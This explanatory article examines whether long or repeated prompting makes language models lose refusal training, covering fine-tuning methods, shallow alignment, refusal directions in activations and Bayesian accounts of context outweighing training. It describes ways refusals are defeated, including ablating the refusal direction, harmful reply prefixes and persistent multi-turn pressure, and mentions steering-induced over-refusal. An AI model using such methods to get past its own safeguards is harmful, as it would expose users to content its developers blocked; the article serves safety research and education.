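# Can Repeated Prompting Make a Language Model Forget Its Refusal Training?

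## What refusal training is and what forgetting it would mean

Language models such as the ones behind ChatGPT decline some requests because their developers trained them to. This refusal training should work however long a conversation runs, but it does not always. In August 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most*, a statement about users in acute distress, that in long interactions "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks the company's safeguards.

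It is puzzling how a model could literally forget its refusal training during a conversation, because training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and these don't change as it talks. ChatGPT's behaviour got worse over the conversation, but it is not obvious why, or whether "forgetting" is a good word for it.

### Weights and context

The numbers are the model's weights. A language model is a neural network, made of simple processing units, and each weight is the strength of a connection between two of them. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, training adjusts these strengths whenever the model makes mistakes. Using the model afterwards, including chatting with it, is a separate process called inference. Inference doesn't change the weights, so the model produces its thousandth reply with the same weights as its first.

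The context does change. It consists of all the text the model reads before its next reply, including earlier turns of the conversation. The model keeps no record of the chat, so the surrounding software gives it the transcript again, or as much as fits, each time it replies.

A model with weights θ assigns a probability p(y | x; θ) to each possible reply y, given a context x. Training changes θ. The text of a conversation becomes part of x and can substantially alter the model's behaviour without changing θ, which researchers call in-context learning. Most systems also draw each reply at random from these probabilities, so the same model with the same context may refuse on one try and comply on the next.

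### How training teaches a model to refuse

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, using billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. The resulting base model contains a lot of knowledge but doesn't consistently refuse any kind of request. Developers later train it to refuse through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data.

The simplest form of refusal training is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with the replies they want and adjust θ to make those replies more probable, word by word. To teach refusal, they include harmful prompts paired with polite refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier experiments, reports that when only about 5% of the examples are refusals, a model often answers about 95% of harmful prompts safely.

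It is less certain what the model learns from such examples. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split the typical target reply into a stock refusal statement and a rationale that explains it. Models trained on the stock statements relied more on superficial cues, and could refuse a question about where to "shoot a good photo". Models trained on the rationales alone made fewer such errors and stayed about as safe.

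The other standard method is reinforcement learning from human preferences, where the model generates replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure. Contractors first wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning, then ranked alternative replies. The researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which reply a person would prefer. Finally, they trained the language model on about 31,000 prompts, using the reward model's output as the score.

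That project aimed at following instructions in general. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic applied the method to refusal in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They asked crowdworkers to provoke a model into harmful replies and, at each step of the conversation, to pick the more harmful of two replies. Other workers asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful reply. A reward model trained on only one of these collections did much worse than chance on the other, which suggests how strongly the two goals conflict. Training on a mixture of the two worked, and encouraged "the polite refusal of harmful requests". Models trained for helpfulness alone were far easier to provoke into harmful replies.

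These conversations had several turns, but Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, describe most safety training as using short, single-prompt examples with feedback on isolated replies. If they are right about current practice, most models have had little direct training in refusing late in a long chat.

Newer methods change what the model learns from. In the older preference methods, the rules are used only to produce labels, and the trained model never sees their text. This is also true of the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022), where a model applies written principles in place of crowdworkers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes an alternative for models that reason in writing before they answer. Developers put the safety rules into the prompt, collect reasoning and answers that refer to them, delete the rules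 from the prompt, and train on what remains. The model then has to recall the rules without seeing them. Anthropic has taken a related approach with the long "constitution" it published for its Claude models in January 2026, which explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants. Anthropic uses the document at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to write training data.

OpenAI has also made the choice between complying and refusing less strict. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind GPT-5, which multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer gets 0 for safety, so its total is 0 however useful it is. A curt refusal is safe but unhelpful, so its total is low. The model therefore scores best with a high-level partial answer or a refusal that offers alternatives.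 This complicates counting refusals, because a safe reply no longer has to be a refusal.

All of these methods store their results in the weights.

### Three ways to lose a refusal, and how to tell them apart

The first possibility is that the conversation influences the model more than its training does, while the weights stay unchanged. Salmani and Lewis designed their experiment to isolate this. They used three models with publicly available weights, did no fine-tuning, and had a second copy of each model play a persistent user. Safe replies still became rarer as the conversations grew longer. Salmani and Lewis tentatively suggest that earlier requests, half-concessions and unsafe replies remain in the context and make further compliance more likely.

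The test for forgetting is to repeat the request in a new, empty conversation with the same model. If the model refuses again, the refusal training is still in its weights. One try proves little because replies vary by chance, so the test has to compare refusal rates over many tries. Salmani and Lewis in effect ran this test thousands of times, since every conversation restarted from the same weights and the same opening request. The great majority of first replies were safe.

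A new conversation doesn't always start empty, however, because some systems save notes or records from one conversation and put them into the context of later ones. Developers of AI agents commonly supply this stored memory as a tool. It could carry a weakened refusal from one day to the next with no change in the weights. It could also carry caution. In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI mentions research into making ChatGPT respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another. Comparing new conversations with the memory switched on and with it cleared would test whether memory has an effect.

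Finally, someone may have changed the model's weights by training it further. Users cannot do this by talking to the model, but developers can later train on what users type. Ouyang and colleagues built their training set largely from prompts that customers had typed into a test interface, with a notice that OpenAI might use them for training. Bai and colleagues retrained their models roughly weekly on fresh feedback. In both cases, the model changed only when the developer chose to carry out a separate training run.

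| What weakened the refusal | New conversation, memory on | New conversation, memory cleared |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier conversation only | Refusal returns | Refusal returns |
| Stored memory | Refusal stays weak | Refusal returns |
| Changed weights | Refusal stays weak | Refusal stays weak |

Confirming the bottom row also requires comparing the model with the older copy of its weights. Researchers who have the files can do this, but customers of a hosted service usually can't, and any change they see may come from the company altering its hidden instructions or content filters instead of the model. Even if the model refuses weakly in a blank conversation, we can't tell from that alone whether the refusal was suppressed, with its basis still in the weights, or erased, so that developers would have to teach it again.

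### Forgetting and unlearning

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier skill as a network trains on something new. It happens because the same weights serve many tasks, and training on the new task changes them without preserving what the old tasks need. The literature goes back to Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen's paper on "catastrophic interference" in small networks, which is still cited in work on language models such as *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2026). *MSSR* (2026) describes the usual setting for language models as fine-tuning on one task after another, with performance on the earlier tasks falling as the model acquires new knowledge. A model that loses its refusals after fine-tuning on customer-service transcripts, for example, would fit this description.

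Machine unlearning is a deliberate process, which Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) define in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* as the "targeted removal of the effect of training data from the trained model". Much of the early interest came from European privacy law, which lets people demand the deletion of their data. The strict standard is retraining from scratch, which *The Unseen Threat* (2026) states formally. If A is the training procedure, S the full training set and F the part to forget, exact unlearning must produce A(S without F), the model that would have resulted from training without F.

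If F is the set of refusal examples, a model has unlearned refusal, in this sense, when it has the weights of a model never trained on F. Neither a long conversation nor a file of saved notes can produce those weights, because both leave the weights at A(S), where training put them. Ordinary fine-tuning does change the weights, but "unlearning" usually overstates the result, because it does not target F and falls far short of the standard of retraining without F. Bogen and colleagues place targeted unlearning and catastrophic forgetting on a spectrum, and most accidental loss of refusals belongs at the forgetting end.

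Researchers working on generative models have also used "unlearning" more loosely, to include keeping certain content out of a model's outputs, whatever the weights contain. In that sense, someone could say that a persistent user made a chatbot unlearn its refusals. Bogen and colleagues object to treating the two senses as one, because removing information and suppressing outputs are different goals that need different methods. Their objection has some force here, because the loose sense would hide the difference between removing refusals and suppressing them, which a new conversation reveals.

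### Two measures

Studies of fading refusals mostly report one of two numbers. The safe-response rate is the share of replies at a given turn that a person or a second model judges safe. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model gives the harmful content sought, and it depends heavily on what counts as an attempt.

Suppose a tester holds four conversations, A to D, with three replies each. All the first replies are safe. A and C produce unsafe replies at the second turn, and B and C do at the third. The safe-response rate is therefore 100% at the first turn and 50% at the second and third. Four of the twelve replies are unsafe, so the attack success rate per reply is 33%. Three of the four conversations contain at least one unsafe reply, so the attack success rate per conversation is 75%.

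The same gap appears in real data. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested eight models in three-turn medical conversations in which the user says they intend to treat themselves. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick gave unsafe replies in 55% of conversations at the first turn and about 83% at each of the next two. Overall, 74% of its replies were unsafe, but 90.6% of its conversations contained at least one unsafe reply. Across all eight models, 10.1% of conversations went from safe to unsafe and back to safe, so a model that stops refusing can start again within the same conversation.

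Counting failures per conversation can also make refusals seem to weaken when they have not. If a model had a constant, independent 10% chance of an unsafe reply at every turn, 65% of ten-turn conversations would contain a failure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that repeated attempts inflate the figure in the same way: a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. A rising count of failed conversations is therefore weak evidence that refusals are wearing down, and a safe-response rate that falls from turn to turn is much better evidence.

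The measured failure rate still depends on how accurate the judge is. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each fail half the time, scored by a judge that is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of error on each, the measured rates average 60% for one and 46% for the other. Salmani and Lewis used a single classifier, Llama Guard, for every reply and left checks by other classifiers or human reviewers to future work. If Llama Guard's accuracy changes as conversations grow longer, that would look like a change in the model in their figures.

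## What refusal training changes inside a model

Researchers who have a model's weights can look beyond the replies a judge sees and compare the refusal-trained model with the base model it came from. Some compare the probabilities that the two models assign to each word of a reply. Others study activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes to produce those probabilities. Nearly all of this work uses open models with roughly 1 to 72 billion weights, so its findings are less certain to apply to the leading commercial models.

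### The first few words of a reply

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position k it assigns a probability to every possible next token v, given the prompt x and the tokens y₍<k₎ already written. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how far refusal training had moved these probabilities at each position. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained ("aligned") model and its base model:

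D(k) = Σᵥ p_aligned(v | x, y₍<k₎) · log [ p_aligned(v | x, y₍<k₎) / p_base(v | x, y₍<k₎) ]

The divergence is zero where the two models assign the same probabilities to the next token, and it grows as those probabilities differ more. Suppose only two next tokens were possible, one leading to a refusal and one to an answer. If the base model gives the refusal token a probability of 10% and the trained model gives it 95%, the divergence is about 2.0. If the trained model gives it 12% instead, the divergence is about 0.002.

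Qi and colleagues paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers, then had the base and trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B predict each answer token by token. Each model's two versions differed much more in their predictions of the first few tokens than of the later ones. The trained versions were very unlikely to start a harmful answer, but partway into one, they predicted the next token much as the base versions did. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

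The base models also gave few harmful replies when Qi and colleagues started their replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". This opening reduced the share of instructions that drew harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. Pretraining had already taught both models how to continue a refusal, so refusal training mainly had to teach them to start one. When the trained models had to continue from a harmful opening, their attack success rate per reply rose from near zero to more than 50% as the opening got longer.

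Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training methods never deal with the later tokens. In supervised fine-tuning, the refusals people write as examples begin with the first word, and hardly anyone would write an answer that starts to help and then refuses. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and once nearly all of those open with a refusal, there is rarely a half-finished harmful answer to penalise.

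Mathematics also helps explain why refusal training mostly affects a refusal's opening words. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on a model's score for the correct next token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If p is 0.01 for the first word of a refusal and 0.95 for a word in the middle, the pushes are 0.99 and 0.05. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, that the training signal nearly vanishes where the base model is nearly certain how a refusal continues. Their measurements fit this only loosely. In two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but they treat values of around 0.5 as high, and at 0.5 the push is still half its maximum. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that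 early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive corrections from many positions at once.

Shallowness results from particular training methods and is not a fixed property of language models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) and *SAVeR²* (2026) both describe training whose effect lasts well into the reply. Shallowness also does not mean that training changed only the model's phrasing, a reading that *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, specifically warns against.

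The "shallow" in shallow alignment refers to depth within a single reply, not within a conversation. Every turn starts a new reply, so the model can produce its trained opening at the fiftieth turn just as it could at the first. Shallow alignment therefore can't explain by itself why refusals would fade as a conversation grows. It does explain why the opening matters so much. If something in the context makes the model less likely to start with a refusal, the rest of the reply will do little to correct it.

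### The refusal direction

Researchers can examine a model's activations to see what happens before it writes its first word. At every token, each layer's activations form a list of numbers, usually thousands long. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers, and a consistent difference between two groups of points as a direction in that space.

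Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the activations just after the end of the instruction, where the model is about to reply. Then they subtracted one average from the other:

r = (average activation on harmful instructions) − (average activation on harmless instructions)

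This gave one candidate for each layer and token position. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions while changing other behaviour least. Projecting the activation from a new request onto r gives the strength of the refusal direction for that request.

Arditi and colleagues removed and added the direction r to test whether it causes refusals or merely accompanies them. When they removed r, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing. When they added more of it, models refused harmless requests as well. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The result held across 13 open chat models, and removing r had little effect on their other abilities.

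Even in these models, refusal doesn't always depend on the direction alone. With the direction removed, Llama-2 7B produced the harmful content for 79.9% of test requests when it had no system prompt, the standing instructions a developer puts at the start of the context. It did so for only 22.6% when it had its usual system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. Qwen 7B showed no such gap. Arditi and colleagues doubt that the wording of the prompts fully explains the difference between the two model families, but the Llama result shows that text in the context can make a model refuse requests it would otherwise have answered, even after the direction is removed.

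Arditi and colleagues studied finished chat models, so they could not tell when the refusal direction appears during training. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) traced it through OLMo-3, whose developer, Ai2, publishes weights from many stages of training. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. The same method for finding the direction, applied to the base model, gave one whose cosine with the final refusal direction was 0.155. That is about twice the level expected by chance, so the base model contained a faint precursor, but most of the direction formed during post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining).

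By contrast, the direction in OLMo-3's activity that distinguishes moral from neutral content was almost fully formed by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning rotated it by about 40 degrees, and later stages did not change it. Removing the refusal direction cut the model's refusal rate from 25% to zero but lowered its score on moral judgments only from 0.75 to 0.73. This is probably the clearest before-and-after evidence that refusal is a late addition to existing abilities, though it comes from one 7-billion-parameter model.

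### One direction or several

The title of the 2024 paper suggests that each model has a single refusal direction. Later work has mostly confirmed that one direction is enough to control refusals of harmful requests, but it has not confirmed that each model has only one.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. In every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of up to five dimensions in which any direction controls refusal. Removing the directions they found by optimisation also had smaller side effects. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, removing the averaged direction lowered Gemma 2 9B's score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing an optimised one lowered it only to 56.7. The averaged direction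 evidently carries more than refusal.

A model can have several perpendicular refusal directions without having several refusal mechanisms. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other weakened in later layers. They therefore applied a stricter test, in which removing either direction had to leave the other's strength unchanged throughout the network. Some directions passed, and removing more of them together weakened refusal further, which is good evidence that refusal has more than one independent basis. The number of independent bases is unknown, because each additional direction had less effect than the last and the search used the same target replies throughout.

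Different kinds of refusal also correspond to different directions inside the model. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed separate directions for 11 categories, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. These directions partly overlapped, with cosines typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or by asking for missing details. Removing the safety direction was more selective, since refusals of harmful requests fell sharply but the models still declined roughly 30–50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*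 (2026) similarly splits the refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B into two components about 75 degrees apart, one for harmful requests and one for questions about the model itself.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found that one dimension was enough to reliably control safety refusals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and that several distinct directions worked about equally well. Even five dimensions were not enough to control refusals of harmless questions, which the models gave because an instruction told them to refuse everything. These results largely resolve the dispute, because a single direction can be sufficient, as Arditi and colleagues showed, and a model can contain several such directions. The important point for forgetting is that changing very little of the model's activity can stop safety refusals.

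### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The 2024 method compares harmful with harmless requests, so the direction it finds could represent either a request's harmfulness or the decision to refuse it. Researchers often assumed that the two were the same. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated them by looking at harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

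Zhao and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token before the reply, after the fixed markers that chat software adds to show that the user's turn is over. At the end of the instruction, activations for harmful requests that the model went on to answer resembled those for other harmful requests. Just before the reply, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model answers. In Llama 2, the cosine between the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction was only about 0.1, according to their conference slides.

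Strengthening either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show what each one does. Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. Pushing a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", but pushing it along the refusal direction did not.

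In an online discussion of the work, a reader objected that "No" is itself a refusing word. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may well be shallow in this way, producing words that mean refusal without any deeper decision to decline. The test does show that the two directions have different effects. But if the refusal direction produces "No" regardless, that answer is weak evidence that the model still judges the request harmless.

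Later studies also place the two signals in different layers. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that, in a multilingual model, the signal separating harmful from harmless requests peaked at the ninth layer. The change that accompanies refusal was nearly perpendicular to that signal and kept growing, reaching about 37 times its fourth-layer size by the eighteenth layer. The languages shared the harm signal, which was stronger in English, but refusal was uneven across them. A model can therefore have the harm signal in a language in which it often fails to refuse.

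The harm signal also seems to persist during a harmful reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested this by inserting, partway through a reply, the markers that normally open the model's turn. The signal at those markers became clearer the further the harmful reply had gone, though it was much fainter in the surrounding words. Together with shallow alignment, this suggests that a model can continue a harmful answer while its activations increasingly mark the answer as harmful.

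The best test so far gives only partial support to the idea that a model internally represents a request as harmful even when it answers it. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compared pairs of models, from a set of 15, on requests that one refused and the other answered. The request is equally harmful in both cases, so an internal signal that tracks which model refused must reflect the decision rather than the harm. The signal tracked the decision just before the reply but mostly didn't at the end of the instruction, which confirms the separation between harm and refusal that Zhao and colleagues reported.

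But the harm signal was not very good at detecting harm, and it got worse when Mishra and colleagues reworded the requests or framed them persuasively. In every model, a simple classifier based on word frequencies ranked the requests better than the harm detector Zhao and colleagues built from the signal. The signal just before the reply identified 44% of harmful requests, while the models refused 32% at the same rate of false alarms, but that gain followed the models' own decisions. The signal at the end of the instruction may reflect a reaction to alarming wording more than an understanding of harm.

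Models also differ in how much of what they detect affects whether they refuse. Reblitz-Richardson transplanted parts of the moral-content activity between matched pairs of requests in OLMo-3. Larger transplants changed the model's moral judgments more, but their effect on refusal levelled off at what a single harm signal produced. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, because its refusals drew on broader moral content. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) finds a similar gap outside safety, where models detect when a mathematics or coding question has no valid answer but often answer it anyway because that signal doesn't feed into refusal.

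### What a thin change predicts

If refusal training mostly adds a tendency to open with a refusal, triggered by a narrow signal, then the model can still write the harmful answer. It also keeps all the other tendencies it learned in pretraining and instruction training, such as continuing a pattern, staying in character and doing what the user asks. The tendency to refuse has to outweigh these each time the model begins a reply.

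A prompt could make a model refuse less often without changing its weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training raises the log-odds that a reply opens with a refusal from −2 to 3, which raises the probability from 12% to 95%. If the context then lowers the log-odds by 3, the probability falls to 50%, even though training still adds 5 to the log-odds.

The competing influence can apparently suppress refusal through changes elsewhere in the model's activity, without acting on the refusal direction itself. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) studied a direction that is associated with a compliant persona and suppresses refusal when strengthened. The cosine between this direction and the refusal direction was −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model. It would be close to −1 if the persona direction worked by directly cancelling the refusal direction.

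These experiments mostly used single requests, and researchers made many of the changes directly to the activations, which no chatbot user can do. The results make it plausible that a long or insistent conversation could outweigh refusal training, but they can't establish how often that happens. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) found that later fine-tuning can displace the refusal structure itself. A conversation can't do this, so refusals should return in a new, empty conversation.

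## How a prompt can outweigh training while the weights stay fixed

Several groups have tried to work out how much context it takes to outweigh refusal training. The most developed answer uses probability theory, treating the model's training as a starting estimate and the conversation as evidence.

### Prior odds and evidence

During pretraining, a language model learns to continue many kinds of text, including chat logs in which an assistant refuses and others in which it answers anything. On the Bayesian account of in-context learning, the model behaves as if it assigns each kind of text a probability and updates it by Bayes' theorem as the context grows.

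Suppose there are only two kinds. In c the assistant gives harmful answers, and in c′ it refuses them. If x is the context, Bayes' theorem gives

log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The left side is the log odds of harmful behaviour, which are zero when its probability is 50%. The first term on the right is the log odds before the conversation begins, called the log prior odds, which refusal training lowers. The last term is the evidence in the context, which measures how much more probable the conversation is under c than under c′.

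An example with invented numbers shows how the two terms trade off. Suppose refusal training has left harmful behaviour with a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, so the log prior odds are −9.2. Suppose also that each exchange in the context is about 1.65 times as probable under c as under c′, which adds 0.5 to the log odds. The log odds after n exchanges are −9.2 + 0.5n, so they reach zero after about 18.

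The probability stays low for some time and then rises quickly, from 1.5% after 10 exchanges to 10% after 14 and 86% after 22. Someone who tested this model for only 10 exchanges would conclude that its refusals were holding up well. Clearing the conversation returns the evidence term to zero and the log odds to −9.2.

More refusal training delays the change, but not in proportion to how much rarer it makes harmful behaviour at the start. Lowering the prior a hundredfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, adds only about nine exchanges before the odds are even, for a total of about 28.

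### What training does to the prior

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this account into a law that they could fit to data. They considered a context made of n examples of a single behaviour. The behaviour has a prior ρ⁺ and gives each example a probability P⁺, while the alternatives have a prior ρ⁻ and give it P⁻. The probability of the next example is then

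p(next | n examples) = [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn+1) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn+1)] / [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn)]

K is a fitted constant that reflects how strongly each example affects the model. The ratio of the two terms in the denominator is the odds of the behaviour after n examples, so each example raises the log odds by K·log(P⁺/P⁻), which is the 0.5 in the invented example. With enough examples, the prediction approaches P⁺ for any ρ⁺ above zero, however small.

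The law distinguishes refusal training that lowers ρ⁺, which only postpones the behaviour, from training that lowers P⁺ or K. A lower P⁺ would mean the model knows less about the behaviour, and a lower K would mean it learns the behaviour less readily from examples.

Arora and colleagues first tested the law on small models with up to 114 million weights, which they trained from scratch on sequences from five artificial random processes. The five processes were equally common in the training data, and the fitted priors came out roughly equal. They also fitted the law to the first 5% of each learning curve and used it to predict the rest. Its average error was 4.9% of the average probability, compared with 6.2% for the best of three rival formulas.

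They then fine-tuned these models to favour one process over the other four. Small amounts of supervised fine-tuning shifted the prior sharply but left the models' knowledge of each process largely intact. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before examples in the context could no longer bring back the unfavoured processes.

The second method tested was direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs without a separate reward model. It reduced the probabilities within all five processes, even the favoured one, and every formula fitted worse as training went on. So whether later training changes only the prior depends on the method and on how much of it developers apply.

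The most relevant result for refusals comes from Arora and colleagues, who compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with the refusal-trained "Instruct" version. They filled the context with examples of harmful behaviour and fitted the law to both. The Instruct version had a lower prior for harmful answers and for three unpleasant personas, but as examples accumulated, the fitted probability of the behaviour approached its maximum in both versions. Alignment had made harmful behaviour less likely at the outset, but no harder to learn from context. They suggest this may be because instruction tuning uses too little computing power compared with pretraining.

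This evidence is suggestive and comes from one pair of models. Nobody can observe ρ or P in a real model, so the conclusion about learnability depends on the formula used to estimate them. Across seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion weights, a plain logistic curve fitted slightly better than this formula, with an average error of 0.160 against 0.163, and most differences between the formulas were not statistically significant. For this reason, Arora and colleagues say that their results are compatible with a Bayesian interpretation but don't prove it.

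### S-shaped curves and a tipping point

A stronger test would change the prior directly and see whether the curve moves as predicted. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, did this by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations, much as Arditi and colleagues did with the refusal direction. They predicted that steering would shift the log odds by a fixed amount whatever the context contained:

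log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log prior odds, m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of exchanges in the context, and a, γ and α are constants fitted to the data. Bigelow and colleagues included α to allow for diminishing returns, because earlier work had found that models learn less from each additional example. If α is 0, every exchange adds the same evidence, while if α is 0.5, the evidence grows only with the square root of N.

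Researchers showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered yes-or-no questions about itself in keeping with a persona, such as a psychopath or a narcissist, then measured the probability that the model would answer the next question in the same way. Plotted against N^(1−α), this probability followed an S-shaped curve that was steepest around 50%. Steering towards the persona moved the curve to the left, so the model needed fewer examples, and steering away moved it to the right. A test with no persona, in which the model had to learn scrambled labels for the mood of a sentence, gave similar results.

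Setting the log odds to zero gives the tipping point, where the persona becomes more likely than not:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

Predicted and measured probabilities correlated at 0.98 on held-out data, averaged over five personas, and predicted and measured tipping points correlated at 0.97.

These figures are impressive for an equation with four constants, but Bigelow and colleagues tested it on the same model and personas they had used to fit it, holding out only some steering strengths. The correlation therefore supports the claim that the effects of steering and context add up in log odds, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone could predict the tipping point for a new behaviour. They also chose personas that they expected the model to pick up within 128 examples, and they fitted averages over many contexts, which are smoother than any single conversation. None of the questions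 asked for anything harmful, so the experiment did not test refusal.

The value of α makes an enormous difference. The table repeats the invented example with both kinds of growth.

| Prior probability of harmful behaviour (illustrative) | Even odds if evidence grows by 0.5 per exchange | Even odds if evidence is 0.5 × √n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 18 exchanges | about 340 exchanges |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 28 exchanges | about 760 exchanges |

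With square-root growth, a hundredfold reduction in the prior takes about 420 more exchanges to overcome, compared with nine under steady growth. The probability also rises far more gradually. At the higher prior, it goes from 5% at about the 160th exchange to 95% at about the 590th, whereas steady growth covers that range in roughly 12 exchanges. Extra refusal training therefore helps much more if each new exchange has less effect than the last, but we can't infer from persona questions how quickly that effect shrinks for refusals.

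Training that made each exchange count for less would help in both cases. At the higher prior, halving the 0.5 to 0.25 raises the number of exchanges needed to reach even odds from 18 to about 37 in one case and from 340 to nearly 1,360 in the other. It therefore matters a lot whether alignment changes only the prior or also reduces how much each exchange counts.

### A theorem about non-zero probabilities

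If evidence can accumulate without limit, no prior above zero is low enough to be safe. Wolf, Wies and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023). They write the model's distribution over texts as a mixture,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

where P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is the rest, and α (unrelated to the exponent above) is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. A scoring function rates the behaviour in a text from −1 for the worst to +1 for the best.

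The mixture alone assumes very little, because any distribution can be split into two parts. The theorem also requires the behaviour P₋ produces to stay bad, with an average score of γ or lower, whatever text comes before. The two components must also remain distinguishable, meaning that each further sentence drawn from P₋ must favour P₋ over P₊ by at least β units of log evidence on average. This is a condition on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the components.

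Under these assumptions, some prompt will bring the model's average score as close to γ as one likes, or below it. The proof builds this prompt from text that P₋ would produce. Each sentence adds about β units of evidence for P₋, so offsetting the low starting weight takes roughly log(1/α)/β sentences. With α at 1 in 10,000 and β at 0.5, that is about 18 sentences, as in the invented example.

The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that bad behaviour forms a coherent component which stays bad in any context. A model that might produce a harmful sentence by rare accident, and would take it back in the next one, needn't have such a component. People often shorten the theorem to the claim that a prompt can elicit any behaviour of non-zero probability. This is too strong without the theorem's assumptions, because a standard language model gives every possible string of words some tiny probability,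 so "non-zero" excludes almost nothing.

The theorem also shows only that a suitable prompt exists. A user might never find it, it might look nothing like a persistent conversation, and a separate filter on the model's output could still block the result. Where the assumptions hold, refusal training that reduces α makes the necessary prompt longer, but only reducing α to exactly zero rules the prompt out.

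### From repeated examples to real dialogue

Arora and colleagues derived their law for a list of identical examples, and Bigelow and colleagues filled every exchange with answers that fit the persona. Both groups wrote the assistant's side of the conversation themselves. In a real chat the model writes its own side, and a model with refusal training usually starts by refusing.

On the Bayesian account, those refusals count as evidence too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each refusal in the context lowers the log odds of harmful behaviour by 0.5. Twenty refused requests would then lower them from −9.2 to −19.2. So in the simplest version of the account, repetition alone would make the model more likely to refuse than it was when the conversation began.

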